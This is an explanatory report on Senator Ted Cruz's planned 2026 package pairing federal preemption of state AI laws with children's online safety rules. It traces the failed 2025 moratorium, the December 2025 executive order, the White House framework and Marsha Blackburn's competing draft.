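# Ted Cruz's 2026 legislative package on AI and children's online safety

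## How Congress makes such a law, and the failed attempts to block state AI laws in 2025

In March 2026 Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the US Senate's Commerce Committee, said a legislative package on artificial intelligence and children's online safety could come within six weeks. *White House releases AI policy blueprint for Congress* (Haslett and Miller, 2026) reported that the target was the end of April and that Cruz was drafting the bill with the White House and John Thune, the Senate majority leader.

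The package would combine a federal law overriding state AI laws with protections for children who use social media and chatbots. Congress had mostly handled the two subjects separately. Cruz had tried and failed to get an override through the Senate in 2025, while several bills to protect children already had support from both parties. The Senate's voting rules and what happened there in the summer of 2025 help explain why some people thought adding the child protections could help the override pass.

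### From introduction to law

A member of either chamber introduces a bill, which then goes to a committee. Most bills get no further, because the committee's chairman is not required to take them up. The chairman decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, the meeting where the committee amends a bill and votes on sending it to the full chamber. The committee often works from a substitute amendment, which replaces the bill's entire text, and the chairman usually has a large say in the new text.

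This makes Cruz's position unusually strong on AI. Kraus (2026) reports in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that about 37 percent of the Senate's AI bills in the current Congress fell to the Commerce Committee, compared with 16 and 9 percent for the next two committees.

After a markup, the bill needs time on the Senate floor, which the majority leader controls. Senators can prolong debate on most bills indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it. Republicans hold 53 seats, so even if they all vote together, they need at least seven other senators. A bill can pass more quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but any senator can block this by objecting. Cruz objected in September 2026 to a deepfake bill by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*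 (2026).

The House of Representatives, which decides by simple majority, must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it. Because so few bills get through these steps, legislators like to attach their proposals to bills that Congress more or less has to pass, such as the yearly defence bill (the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA) or a big budget bill. In 2025, supporters of overriding state AI laws tried to use both kinds of bill.

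Which committee gets an AI bill depends on what the bill does. The Commerce Committee deals with consumer products, communications and interstate trade. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), it and the House Energy and Commerce Committee would be the first to handle any general AI law. The Judiciary Committee deals with crimes and courts. It has the GUARD Act, a bill by Missouri Republican Josh Hawley to ban companion chatbots (which simulate friendship, romance or emotional support) for minors, and TREY'S Law, Cruz's own bill on settlements involving young people. Senator John Cornyn's office listed both bills in an account of the committee's work. The two committees' work can overlap. By April 2026 both were working on chatbots and minors, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), so a senator unhappy with one chairman's bill could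 look to the other's.

### Two legal terms: preemption and duty of care

Under a principle called preemption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can choose how far a bill limits state law. It can set a floor, which states may exceed with stricter rules of their own, or a ceiling that they may not exceed.

Two state proposals from 2025 show the difference between a federal floor and a ceiling. New York legislators wanted chatbot companies to give out suicide hotline information when self-harm comes up. Minnesota legislators wanted to keep minors off companion chatbots used for recreation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, a statement by Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, lists both as threatened measures. If Congress enacted the New York rule nationwide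 as a floor, Minnesota could still pass its stricter ban, but a ceiling on chatbot rules for minors would prevent it. Erin Houchin, a House Republican from Indiana who works on children's online safety, told The Daily Signal that she would "prefer to see a floor rather than a ceiling", because states react faster to what parents report.

A moratorium is cruder than either. It bars states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years, and it does not have to replace those laws with federal rules.

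A duty of care is a legal obligation on a company to take reasonable care to prevent specified harms. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first written, for example, required companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination by those systems. A company under such a duty has to work out what reasonable care means for its own product, although the Colorado law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed certain listed steps. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a Senate bill by Blackburn, would place a similar duty on online platforms to protect their young users.

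### A ten-year moratorium, by way of the budget

At a hearing in May 2025, Cruz suggested blocking state AI laws. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told him it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company could comply with 50 different sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The House acted before the Senate, passing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had proposed the ban.

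That bill was attractive because it moved through reconciliation, a budget process in which the Senate needs only a simple majority, so the moratorium could become law without a single Democratic vote. However, the Byrd Rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of such bills. Any senator may object to a provision on this ground, and if the Senate parliamentarian (the chamber's adviser on its own rules) agrees, the provision stays only if 60 senators vote to keep it, according to CFO Dive. A plain ban on state laws has little to do with the budget, and Inside Global Tech (2025) judged that the House text would probably have broken the rule.

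So Cruz made the ban a condition of federal funding. Roll Call (2025) reported that his text of 5 June 2025 added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, an existing federal programme for broadband networks, and made eligibility depend on pausing state and local AI rules. A state that took the money would have to keep the pause in place for ten years.

The first big dispute was over how much money a state stood to lose. Shared evenly, $500 million comes to about $10 million a state, which a governor could turn down without much difficulty. The whole broadband programme was worth $42.45 billion. Cruz's committee insisted that only the new $500 million carried the condition, and in a statement in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, it called the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states".

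Opponents read the text differently. A section-by-section analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website cited a clause that barred the programme from committing money to any broadband project until the state certified that it was observing the moratorium. It also cited a clause that seemed to require the certificate even from states that wanted none of the new $500 million. It gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and an AI law already in force. Two legal researchers outside Congress, Arnold and Bullock (2025), largely agreed. They thought a court might conceivably read the text otherwise, but that it would most likely apply to all $42.45 billion.

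The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, first ruled that the provision could stay in the bill without being subject to the 60-vote threshold, as Axios (2025) reported on 22 June. She then reopened the question. According to a release by Senate Democrats, on which Axios based *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), she cleared the provision the second time on the understanding that the conditions applied only to the new $500 million. "The issue is settled", Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The ruling settled the question of Senate procedure, but Arnold and Bullock still thought their concerns applied to the wording as of the afternoon of 30 June, a few hours before the vote.

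### Who wanted it and who did not

Supporters of the moratorium mostly cited the cost of complying with many laws at once. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that a patchwork of state rules falls hardest on small firms, which cannot afford the lawyers, and an association of start-ups agreed. Others stressed competition with China. Some supporters presented the pause as a way to buy time. The National Retail Federation, for example, said it would let Congress set national standards. The weak point of this argument was that the moratorium's text did not require Congress to do so.

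Opposition to the proposal was broad, and much of it came from Cruz's own party. Inside Privacy reported that state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it. The Texas Tribune named Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as the proposal's most ardent Republican critics in the Senate. Texas had just adopted a wide-ranging AI law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator there, warned that the proposal would leave the state unable to enforce protections for children against AI-made child pornography.

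Cruz denied that. According to his committee's release, the moratorium would leave alone "tech-neutral" laws on privacy, child online safety and child sexual abuse material, meaning laws that apply regardless of the technology the offender used. A general ban on sexual images of children would have survived, but a law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human would not have been tech-neutral, because it applies only to AI. States were starting to write such laws in response to reports of children coming to harm. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who was suing a chatbot maker over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, wrote to legislators that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

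### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise and the 99-1 vote

Cruz needed to win over Blackburn. She wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying a performer's voice without consent, and she had spent years on children's online safety. In the last week of June she privately offered Cruz a shorter pause with exemptions for certain state laws, Axios (2025) reported. She announced a deal on the night of 29 June, according to Communications Daily (2025). The pause would last five years instead of ten, and it would exempt laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

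The exemption referred to laws that address AI systems "without undue or disproportionate burden". In a statement for the Senate Commerce Committee, Cantwell predicted that a social media company sued for addicting children would argue that the case unduly burdened its algorithms, and that the state or the parents would have to prove otherwise. She called the text "Section 230 on steroids", after the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Courts might not have agreed with her, because the grammar of the clause leaves room to argue that the burden test covered only judge-made law and not the listed statutes. But companies facing lawsuits would have had good reason to argue that it covered the statutes too, and over five years that argument could have delayed many cases.

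A letter from 130 organisations made the same point about the burden test. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, this appears to have changed Blackburn's mind. She asked Cruz to remove the wording, and when he refused, she dropped the deal. She said that until Congress had passed preemptive laws of its own, such as KOSA and an online privacy framework, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

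Cruz gave a different account. He said that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement", that it protected children and artists, and that it could have "passed easily" had Blackburn kept to it. He blamed its failure on "outside interests", including China, the governor of California and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators on the same side.

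On the night of Monday, 30 June 2025, Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted on it after 4 a.m. the next day, during an overnight session on the budget bill. Cruz, seeing that the amendment would pass, proposed to accept it by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. The amendment passed 99 to 1, with Cruz voting for it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who also opposed the budget bill as a whole, voted against it.

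Route Fifty's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step* (2026) wrongly credits Blackburn with an amendment to impose the ten-year moratorium. She proposed the amendment to remove it, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), which gives the purpose as striking the section on "support for artificial intelligence", the moratorium's official title.

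The 99 to 1 vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium, though people have cited it ever since as proof that the Senate will never preempt state AI laws. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the provision could no longer pass, and its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Jim Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and a firm opponent of the moratorium, observed that it had looked as if it might survive only hours earlier. Still, Cruz's margin was thin. With the Democrats united against him, he could lose three Republicans and still win on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, but at least four Republicans had been openly critical before the deal.

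The budget bill became law on 4 July without the moratorium. Reason, a libertarian magazine that regretted the outcome, counted nearly 100 state AI laws still in force and nearly 1,000 more pending. The IAPP described the leaders of both commerce committees as frustrated with Blackburn over the moratorium's defeat, and predicted that KOSA and her other bills would be much less likely to advance unless those relationships recovered.

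### Cruz's framework and the second attempt

Cruz came back in September 2025 with a broader plan. It had five "pillars", which Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* set out by name:

- "Unleash American Innovation and Long-Term Growth", which covers lighter federal rules, faster permits for infrastructure and more public data for training AI models.
- "Protect Free Speech in the Age of AI", aimed at government censorship in the United States and abroad.
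- "Prevent a Patchwork of Burdensome AI Regulation", where preemption of state laws returns.
- "Stop Nefarious Uses of AI Against Americans", on impersonation scams and AI-made sexual images of children.
- "Defend Human Value and Dignity", on bioethics and opposition to eugenics.

Under the framework's third pillar, Cruz promised clearer federal standards, but he did not explain at the committee's hearing that day what they would contain. The fourth pillar included a proposal to extend the principles of an existing law on sexual deepfakes to schoolchildren. Kraus found this hard to interpret because the law already covered them.

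Only the first pillar came with a bill. The SANDBOX Act would let a company apply for a waiver from a federal regulation that hinders an AI product. The company would have to list the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweigh them. The agency responsible for the regulation would decide, but the company could appeal a refusal to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would make the final decision. A waiver would last up to two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a possible total of ten years. Each year the White House office would also send Congress a list of regulations to repeal or amend permanently, and Congress could act on it by simple majority.

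Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the waivers "hall passes" from the rules that protect the public. Cruz had anticipated such criticism, saying that a sandbox "is not a free pass". He had some grounds for saying so, since the bill leaves statutes passed by Congress untouched and consumers keep their right to sue. But the SANDBOX Act also leaves state laws alone, so Cruz and the industry still needed preemption to address the state laws they had complained about all summer.

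House Republicans led the next attempt that autumn, through the defence bill. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. Cruz told Fox News that discussions were continuing but that "it is the White House that is driving". Thune conceded that the proposal was controversial and spoke of finding something that "preserves states' rights". House Republicans then gave up the idea. Hawley welcomed the retreat and said he too supported a single national standard, adding that "we can start by banning chat bots for minors".

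### The executive order of 11 December 2025

When Congress would not block state AI laws, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It starts from the same complaint about 50 regulatory regimes. The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose part of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allows. This revives the June 2025 approach of using broadband money to pressure states, without requiring a Senate vote.

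The order does not forbid states to pass AI laws, although Haslett and Miller later described it that way. It could not have done so, because only Congress can preempt state law, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* pointed out. The order reflects this limit by directing two White House officials to write a recommendation for Congress.

Child safety comes up in two places. The opening section states that a national framework should "ensure that children are protected". Under Section 8, the recommendation to Congress must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, data centres, or a state's own purchases and use of AI. The sections on the task force and on broadband money contain no such exception, so on the face of the text the Attorney General could still sue over a state's child-safety law.

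Still, the exception was new, and Tech Policy Press read it as an acknowledgement that several legislators whose votes mattered would not compromise on protecting children. The June compromise had treated child safety as one of several exemptions, with a burden test attached. Six months later, the president's order listed it first among the matters a federal law should leave to the states.

### "Something with nothing"

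Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the moratorium was that "you can't preempt something with nothing". Steyer had made a similar objection in July 2025, saying the ban would stop states from protecting residents "while offering nothing in return". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had said that if Washington doesn't act and states aren't allowed to, somebody has in effect decided to put innovation ahead of everything else.

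To meet the objection, a federal law needs some rules of its own, but they don't have to concern children. Congress could have offered rules on dangerous AI models, privacy, or discrimination. Child safety suited the purpose better, largely for practical reasons.

Blackburn, whose change of mind had defeated the moratorium, had named KOSA as one of her conditions. The bill was already written and had 75 co-sponsors from both parties, well over the 60 votes needed to end debate. No general AI bill had nearly as many. Outside the budget process, preemption would need Democratic votes, and Thune said in March 2026 that adding KOSA to the package might attract them. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, mentioned talk of using a children's package "to get AI across the finish line", though she called it mostly speculation. By mid-March, according to PYMNTS's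 *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026), House Republican leaders and the administration were looking to use a children's package to pass preemption, after two failed attempts to pass it with unrelated bills.

The bargain has a flaw that caused trouble later, which is that the state laws industry most wanted to override are largely not about children. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and New York has a similar law. A federal statute on children's accounts or chatbots would not replace these requirements, so people who opposed the moratorium to protect such laws would still get nothing in return for losing them. Those who opposed it on behalf of children would want to know whether states could go further than the new federal protections. If they couldn't,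 and the federal protections were weak, children in the more active states could end up worse off than before.

### Cruz's own record on children online

Before his 2026 package, Cruz wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Trump signed it in May 2025, a few weeks before the fight over the moratorium. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. A victim can notify the platform, which then has 48 hours to remove the image. Kraus, writing in January 2026, called it the only major AI bill that Congress had passed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Cruz cites it when people describe him as an opponent of all AI regulation, and it is a fair counterexample.

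His other main effort is the Kids Off Social Media Act, which he reintroduced early in his chairmanship with Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, along with Chris Murphy of Connecticut and Katie Britt of Alabama. It would set a minimum age of 13 for social media accounts and stop platforms from using algorithms to push content to users under 17. Schools that take federal money for their networks would have to block social media on them. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill and sent it to the full Senate, according to its announcement, *Commerce Committee Advances Cruz-Led Bipartisan Legislation to Improve Kids' Online Safety*.

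Both measures require companies to take specific actions, such as deleting an image, closing an account or switching off a feature. Neither contains a general duty of care like the one in KOSA, which would leave a company, and ultimately a court, to judge whether its design was safe enough for children. But Cruz said in September 2025, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, that Congress needed to do "a lot more" for children online. He worked with Schatz again the following spring, when he turned to chatbots.

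## Cruz's statement of March 2026 and the proposals around it

In the first three weeks of March 2026, Republicans in Washington put forward three plans on AI, children's online safety, or both. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the KIDS Act, a package of child-safety bills, on 5 March. Blackburn released a draft AI law on 18 March, and two days later the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation. Cruz made his forecast the same month. As chairman, he could decide which of these ideas his committee would vote on, but he had not yet published a bill that combined the two subjects.

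### What Cruz said, and when the six weeks ended

The exact day, the setting and Cruz's own words remain unclear. The closest account from the time is *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*, published by the AI policy newsletter Transformer just after the White House framework came out on Friday 20 March. It reports that Cruz had said the week before that his proposal for an AI law would be out by the end of April, which would date the remark to about 9 to 13 March. The article doesn't mention six weeks or children in connection with the remark, so Cruz may have spoken about his plans more than once.

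If he gave the six-week estimate that week, the six weeks ended between 20 and 24 April, shortly before the end-of-April target that Haslett and Miller also reported. If he gave it on another day in March, the six weeks ended between 12 April and 12 May.

Either way, Cruz was only predicting when a proposal would appear. He did not promise a committee vote or a law by then.

The intended contents of Cruz's package are also uncertain. On 20 March, Blair Taylor, a spokesperson for his committee, told Axios (2026) that the committee looked forward to advancing AI legislation with "a number of priorities", like those in Cruz's framework of September 2025. That framework dealt with children mainly in its passage on AI-made sexual images. Cruz could have added his Kids Off Social Media Act, which was already written, but Taylor did not mention it. Most of the public talk of combining AI and children's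 online safety came from the White House, Thune and House Republicans.

When a reporter asked Cruz whether he foresaw a sweeping package or more targeted bills, he said he was still "figuring that out", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous for public*. He wanted to see which parts would do the most good and still get enough support to pass.

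People in Washington still had reason to take the forecast seriously. Four sources told Transformer that Cruz would lead the push for a bill along the lines the White House wanted. The November elections were another reason, because many people expected the Democrats to win at least one chamber, which would make a Republican AI law much harder to pass.

### The White House framework of 20 March

The framework is the legislative recommendation that the executive order of December 2025 required two White House officials to write. It is four pages long and contains seven recommendations. Congress would have to write the definitions, penalties and enforcement rules, because the framework isn't a bill.

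The White House wants Congress to create "commercially reasonable, privacy protective, age-assurance requirements". Age assurance is usually a broader term than age verification, since it can include estimating a user's age as well as checking a document. The White House also wants Congress to make AI services add features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm among minors, and give parents better tools to manage what their children use. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Juggles Kids Privacy And Innovation Push* (2026), the administration wants Congress to clarify how existing children's privacy rules limit the use of children's data to train AI models and target advertisements.

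The White House, however, warns Congress against standards that could "give rise to excessive litigation". A duty of care like the one in KOSA is open to this objection. Cruz's earlier bills instead list required features, which leaves less to argue about in court. Transformer expected any duties on AI companies to be narrow, but noted that this part of the framework places more liability on them than the rest does.

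Five of the other recommendations deal with matters besides children and state laws:

- **Communities.** Congress should turn into law a pledge by data centre companies to pay for energy that offsets their own consumption. It should also make permits easier to get and protect consumers from scams.
- **Creators.** People should have protection against unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness. The administration believes that training AI on copyrighted works is lawful but would leave the question to the courts. Congress could let rights holders negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law, so long as it does not say when a licence is required.
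- **Free speech.** The government should not be able to force technology companies to alter AI-generated content.
- **Innovation.** Developers should get regulatory sandboxes, the idea behind Cruz's SANDBOX Act, and federal data for training models. Existing agencies would oversee AI, with industry helping to write the standards, and Congress would create no new regulator.
- **Education and skills.** These short passages include a request to train government offices to use AI.

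The seventh recommendation is preemption, but its wording leaves unclear which state laws Congress should override. The White House first asks Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", a test that a light requirement might survive. But *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) quotes a much stricter sentence, under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" on the grounds that development is inherently interstate. California's SB 53, the safety law for advanced models, might pass the first test but would have trouble passing the second, however small the burden it imposes.

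The exceptions matter most for children, and descriptions of them differ. *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework as Congress Weighs Competing Legislative Paths*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists child-safety laws among those that states would keep, along with laws on consumer protection, fraud, zoning and a state's own use of AI. Tech Policy Press describes an exception for laws of "general applicability", including those that protect children.

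A state law written specifically to protect children from chatbots would be safe from preemption under Steptoe's reading but could be preempted under the other. Cruz's 2025 promise to spare "tech-neutral" laws had left the same gap.

The December order had told the drafters not to propose preempting state AI laws on child safety. If Tech Policy Press's reading is right, the framework gives children less protection than the order promised. A later Tech Policy Press article, *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, makes roughly this charge and lists "Eliminating protections for children" first among its complaints.

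The administration's opposition to a Utah bill gave critics some support. In February it wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate to oppose the bill, which would have made AI developers publish plans for public safety and child protection, Tech Policy Press reported. The child-protection requirement was evidently not enough to make the bill acceptable to the White House. But the bill covered more than children, so the letter doesn't prove that the White House would oppose every state law on chatbots and minors. In March more than 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about the administration's interference with their AI laws.

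The White House framework also contains nothing on catastrophic risks from advanced models, discrimination by algorithms (except on the basis of political viewpoint), widespread job losses or exports of AI chips. Transformer interpreted this as an attempt to split the people worried about AI along party lines by concentrating on matters that Republican voters care about. A less cynical explanation is that a party's leaders can agree more easily on a short list. The omissions still left Democrats with few reasons to vote for the resulting bill, which could not pass the Senate without some Democratic votes.

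### Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Blackburn's 291-page text was a discussion draft, which a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. The law firm Latham & Watkins called it the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). Blackburn was then running for governor of Tennessee, and had published a summary of her plan the previous December.

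Blackburn presented the draft as a way to carry out the president's wishes. A source told Axios that she had worked on it with the White House (*Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*). Her slogan was nearly the same as that of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, who spoke of "four C's": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. Blackburn's version had "conservatives" instead of censorship.

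For children, though, her draft goes much further than the framework. It includes all of KOSA and the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill on companion chatbots. It also puts a separate duty of care on AI developers, who would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm from their chatbots' design. A company could therefore face a general duty to design a product with care, an age-check requirement, and a ban on offering companion chatbots to minors, all for the same product.

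The draft also includes the NO FAKES Act, a bill Blackburn had co-sponsored with the Democrat Chris Coons, which would give people a federal property right in their voice and likeness. Other provisions would require large employers to report changes that AI causes in their workforce, require watermarks on AI-generated content, and bar federal agencies from buying language models that promote "ideological dogma", of which the draft gives diversity programmes as an example.

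| Subject | White House framework | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Age assurance, tools for parents, and safety features; warns against rules that lead to excessive litigation | Duties of care for platforms and chatbot developers; age verification for chatbots; no AI companions for minors |
| State AI laws | Broad override with listed exceptions | More limited override; states may protect minors more strictly |
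| Training on copyrighted works | Leaves the question to the courts | Restricts it |
| Section 230 | No proposal | Ends the law |
| Advanced AI models | No specific safety rules | Federal testing for severe risks, run by the Department of Energy |
| Political bias | Limits government pressure on technology companies | Requires independent audits of high-risk AI systems |

Lawyers described the draft's preemption of state law differently. Steptoe found that the draft leaves generally applicable state laws alone and that only some of its titles have their own preemption clauses. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, wrote that it would preempt any conflicting state law except one that gives minors greater protection. The two readings differ less than they appear to, because federal law overrides conflicting state laws anyway. On either reading, the draft doesn't go as far as the framework's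 rule that states may not regulate AI development. Tech Policy Press nevertheless thought that some state AI safety laws could be preempted, and saw the testing programme as an attempt to reassure their supporters.

The draft sets a minimum standard for protecting children, which states may exceed. Ariel Fox Johnson, a principal at the consultancy Digital Smarts Law & Policy, told the privacy association IAPP that she had expected the draft to include KOSA, but not a clause letting states go further. In *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, she suggested that Congress may have understood that a federal limit on states' protections for children would be very difficult when the states had passed so many laws and Congress so few.

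Blackburn had asked for this in 2025, when she said Congress should pass KOSA before it blocked state laws. But her draft would have given the companies that wanted preemption more federal duties and less relief from state law than the White House proposed. It would also have taken away Section 230, the law that shields platforms from suits over what their users post.

In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn said her draft's supporters included a bereaved mother, the conservative activist Mike Davis and several groups that campaign for AI safety, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation. Brad Carson, who leads that group, called the White House framework "230 on testosterone", meaning that it would shield AI companies from liability even more than Section 230 shields platforms.

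Cruz's opinion of the draft was unknown, though a source told Axios that Blackburn's office had shown him a copy before releasing it. He and Blackburn had fallen out over the moratorium less than a year before. She needed his support more than he needed hers, at least in committee. On the Senate floor, however, he could lose few Republican votes, and her opposition had already helped defeat the moratorium there.

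### Section 230 in the Senate and in the courts

Blackburn's earlier summary had called for reforms to Section 230, while the March draft would repeal the law altogether. At a Senate hearing on 18 March, the day she released the draft, members of both parties appeared hesitant to repeal the law completely, according to Tech Policy Press. The repeal clause was therefore likely to lose the draft votes, including among people who supported its provisions on children.

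A week later, two jury verdicts showed that platforms could lose in court while Section 230 was still in force. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a trial over social media addiction. That same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking state law by misleading users about safety and failing to protect children. Axios (2026) reported that more than 2,000 lawsuits related to the Los Angeles case were pending, so the case matters well beyond its own damages.

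The plaintiffs in both cases got around Section 230 by treating the platforms as products that can injure their users. In the Los Angeles case, they alleged that the companies had made their products addictive. New Mexico's case was due to continue in May with a second phase on remedies, which could lead to effective age verification, an end to encrypted messages on WhatsApp, and a court-appointed monitor for child safety.

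Republicans drew different conclusions from the Los Angeles verdict. Kat Cammack, a House member from Florida, said, "I don't think that this is the bombshell that everyone thinks that it is," and called it "more of a level-setter" for the talks between the House and Senate. Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and took it as a reason for Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors. Both spoke at an Axios conference in Washington that week, which Axios covered in *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*.

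Hawley was stretching the verdict somewhat, because the jury had considered social media, and whether a chatbot is a defective product is a separate question with different evidence. But he was right that the case supported the idea behind a duty of care, that a jury can judge whether a company designed its product with enough regard for children. The verdict also gives some support to people who want less legislation, since Congress has less need to write a new duty if negligence law already covers the platforms.

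That second argument works only if Congress leaves existing law in place, so it depends on whether a new statute preempts state law. The New Mexico verdict rested on state law. A federal statute that broadly bars states from setting stricter rules on children's online safety could, depending on its wording, block similar cases. The House committee had just widened the preemption language in its children's package and removed KOSA's duty of care. Axios found Republicans split between making platforms liable for harm and relying on lighter rules, mainly transparency and parental controls. After the verdicts, the companies had more to gain from the lighter approach, particularly if it came with broad preemption.

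### One package or separate bills

The administration made its case for joining AI and children's online safety on 24 March at the Hill and Valley Forum, a technology conference in Washington. Sacks said that child safety was "probably the most salient area" and that the aim was to let parents decide what is right for their children. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the challenge was to write a bipartisan bill that could pass both chambers. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "a single national framework that protects children" and avoids a patchwork of state rules, and said that constant shifts in policy confuse the market.

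Their remarks in Nextgov's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step in national AI legislation* (2026) explain why Republicans wanted both preemption and protections for children, but not why both had to be in one bill. The case for combining them was about votes, since preemption had failed twice and children's safety was popular with both parties. Blackburn's condition from 2025 supplied a more principled argument. A single bill would guarantee that the federal protections came no later than preemption, while separate bills might leave the country with preemption alone.

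In *AI and Kids' Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, called instead for targeted laws that address specific harms. It said Blackburn's draft combined several counterproductive policies that would set back the debate on protecting children and hinder AI innovation.

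Much of that objection concerns the contents of Blackburn's draft, and someone who thinks KOSA is bad policy will oppose it just as much as a standalone bill. ITIF's more general point still has some merit. Social media and chatbots can harm children in different ways, and a senator who has to accept or reject 291 pages at once can't easily fix the rules for one without renegotiating the rest.

Tony Samp, who heads AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, told Nextgov that a package could become an omnibus, a large bill to which legislators attach many unrelated measures. He said that "everyone starts piling on", which makes the bill harder to pass, "especially if an AI moratorium is included". An anonymous industry source told Nextgov that they also saw no necessary link between the two subjects. The source expected preemption to be a bargaining chip in any larger package, but saw "no consensus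 around blanket preemption".

Congress's recent record mostly supports these doubts. In July 2024 the Senate passed KOSA together with an update to the children's privacy law, known as COPPA 2.0, without preempting AI laws. Nextgov reported that the Senate passed COPPA 2.0 again on 16 March 2026, as a separate bill. An analyst quoted by The Daily Signal thought that KOSA and the GUARD Act might have enough support in both chambers if Blackburn separated them from the rest of her draft. Supporters of preemption needed the children's bills to get it through the Senate, which had already passed such bills without it.

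The best argument for a package concerns the House, where the 2024 bills died because Republican leaders opposed them. Those leaders now badly wanted preemption, so a combined bill might have given them a reason to accept protections they had previously refused. Supporters of KOSA could plausibly have got more from this trade than from sending the Senate bill to the House alone again.

But the trade required the House and Senate to agree on the protections, and they didn't. The Senate's version of KOSA had bipartisan support and included the duty of care. The House committee had approved a version without that duty along party lines. On 25 March, Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026) warned that disagreements between House and Senate Republicans could derail the effort. Attaching preemption to the children's bills would add a second dispute to the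 one already delaying them.

Cruz also faced pressure in Texas, where 20 state senators from both parties wrote to him and Cornyn on 24 March, calling the House version of KOSA "considerably weaker" than the Senate's. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Texas Lawmakers Demand GOP Fight for Stronger Child Protections Against AI* that they asked for a duty of care and "balanced preemption language". The White House was asking Cruz for a light-touch bill with broad preemption, so he could not easily satisfy both.

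The administration wanted Congress to pass a law by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, and Sacks told Bloomberg that a bipartisan bill might be possible within months. But the newsletter Axios PM (2026) said it would be "incredibly hard" for Congress to pass anything like the framework, even with Republicans in control of both chambers.

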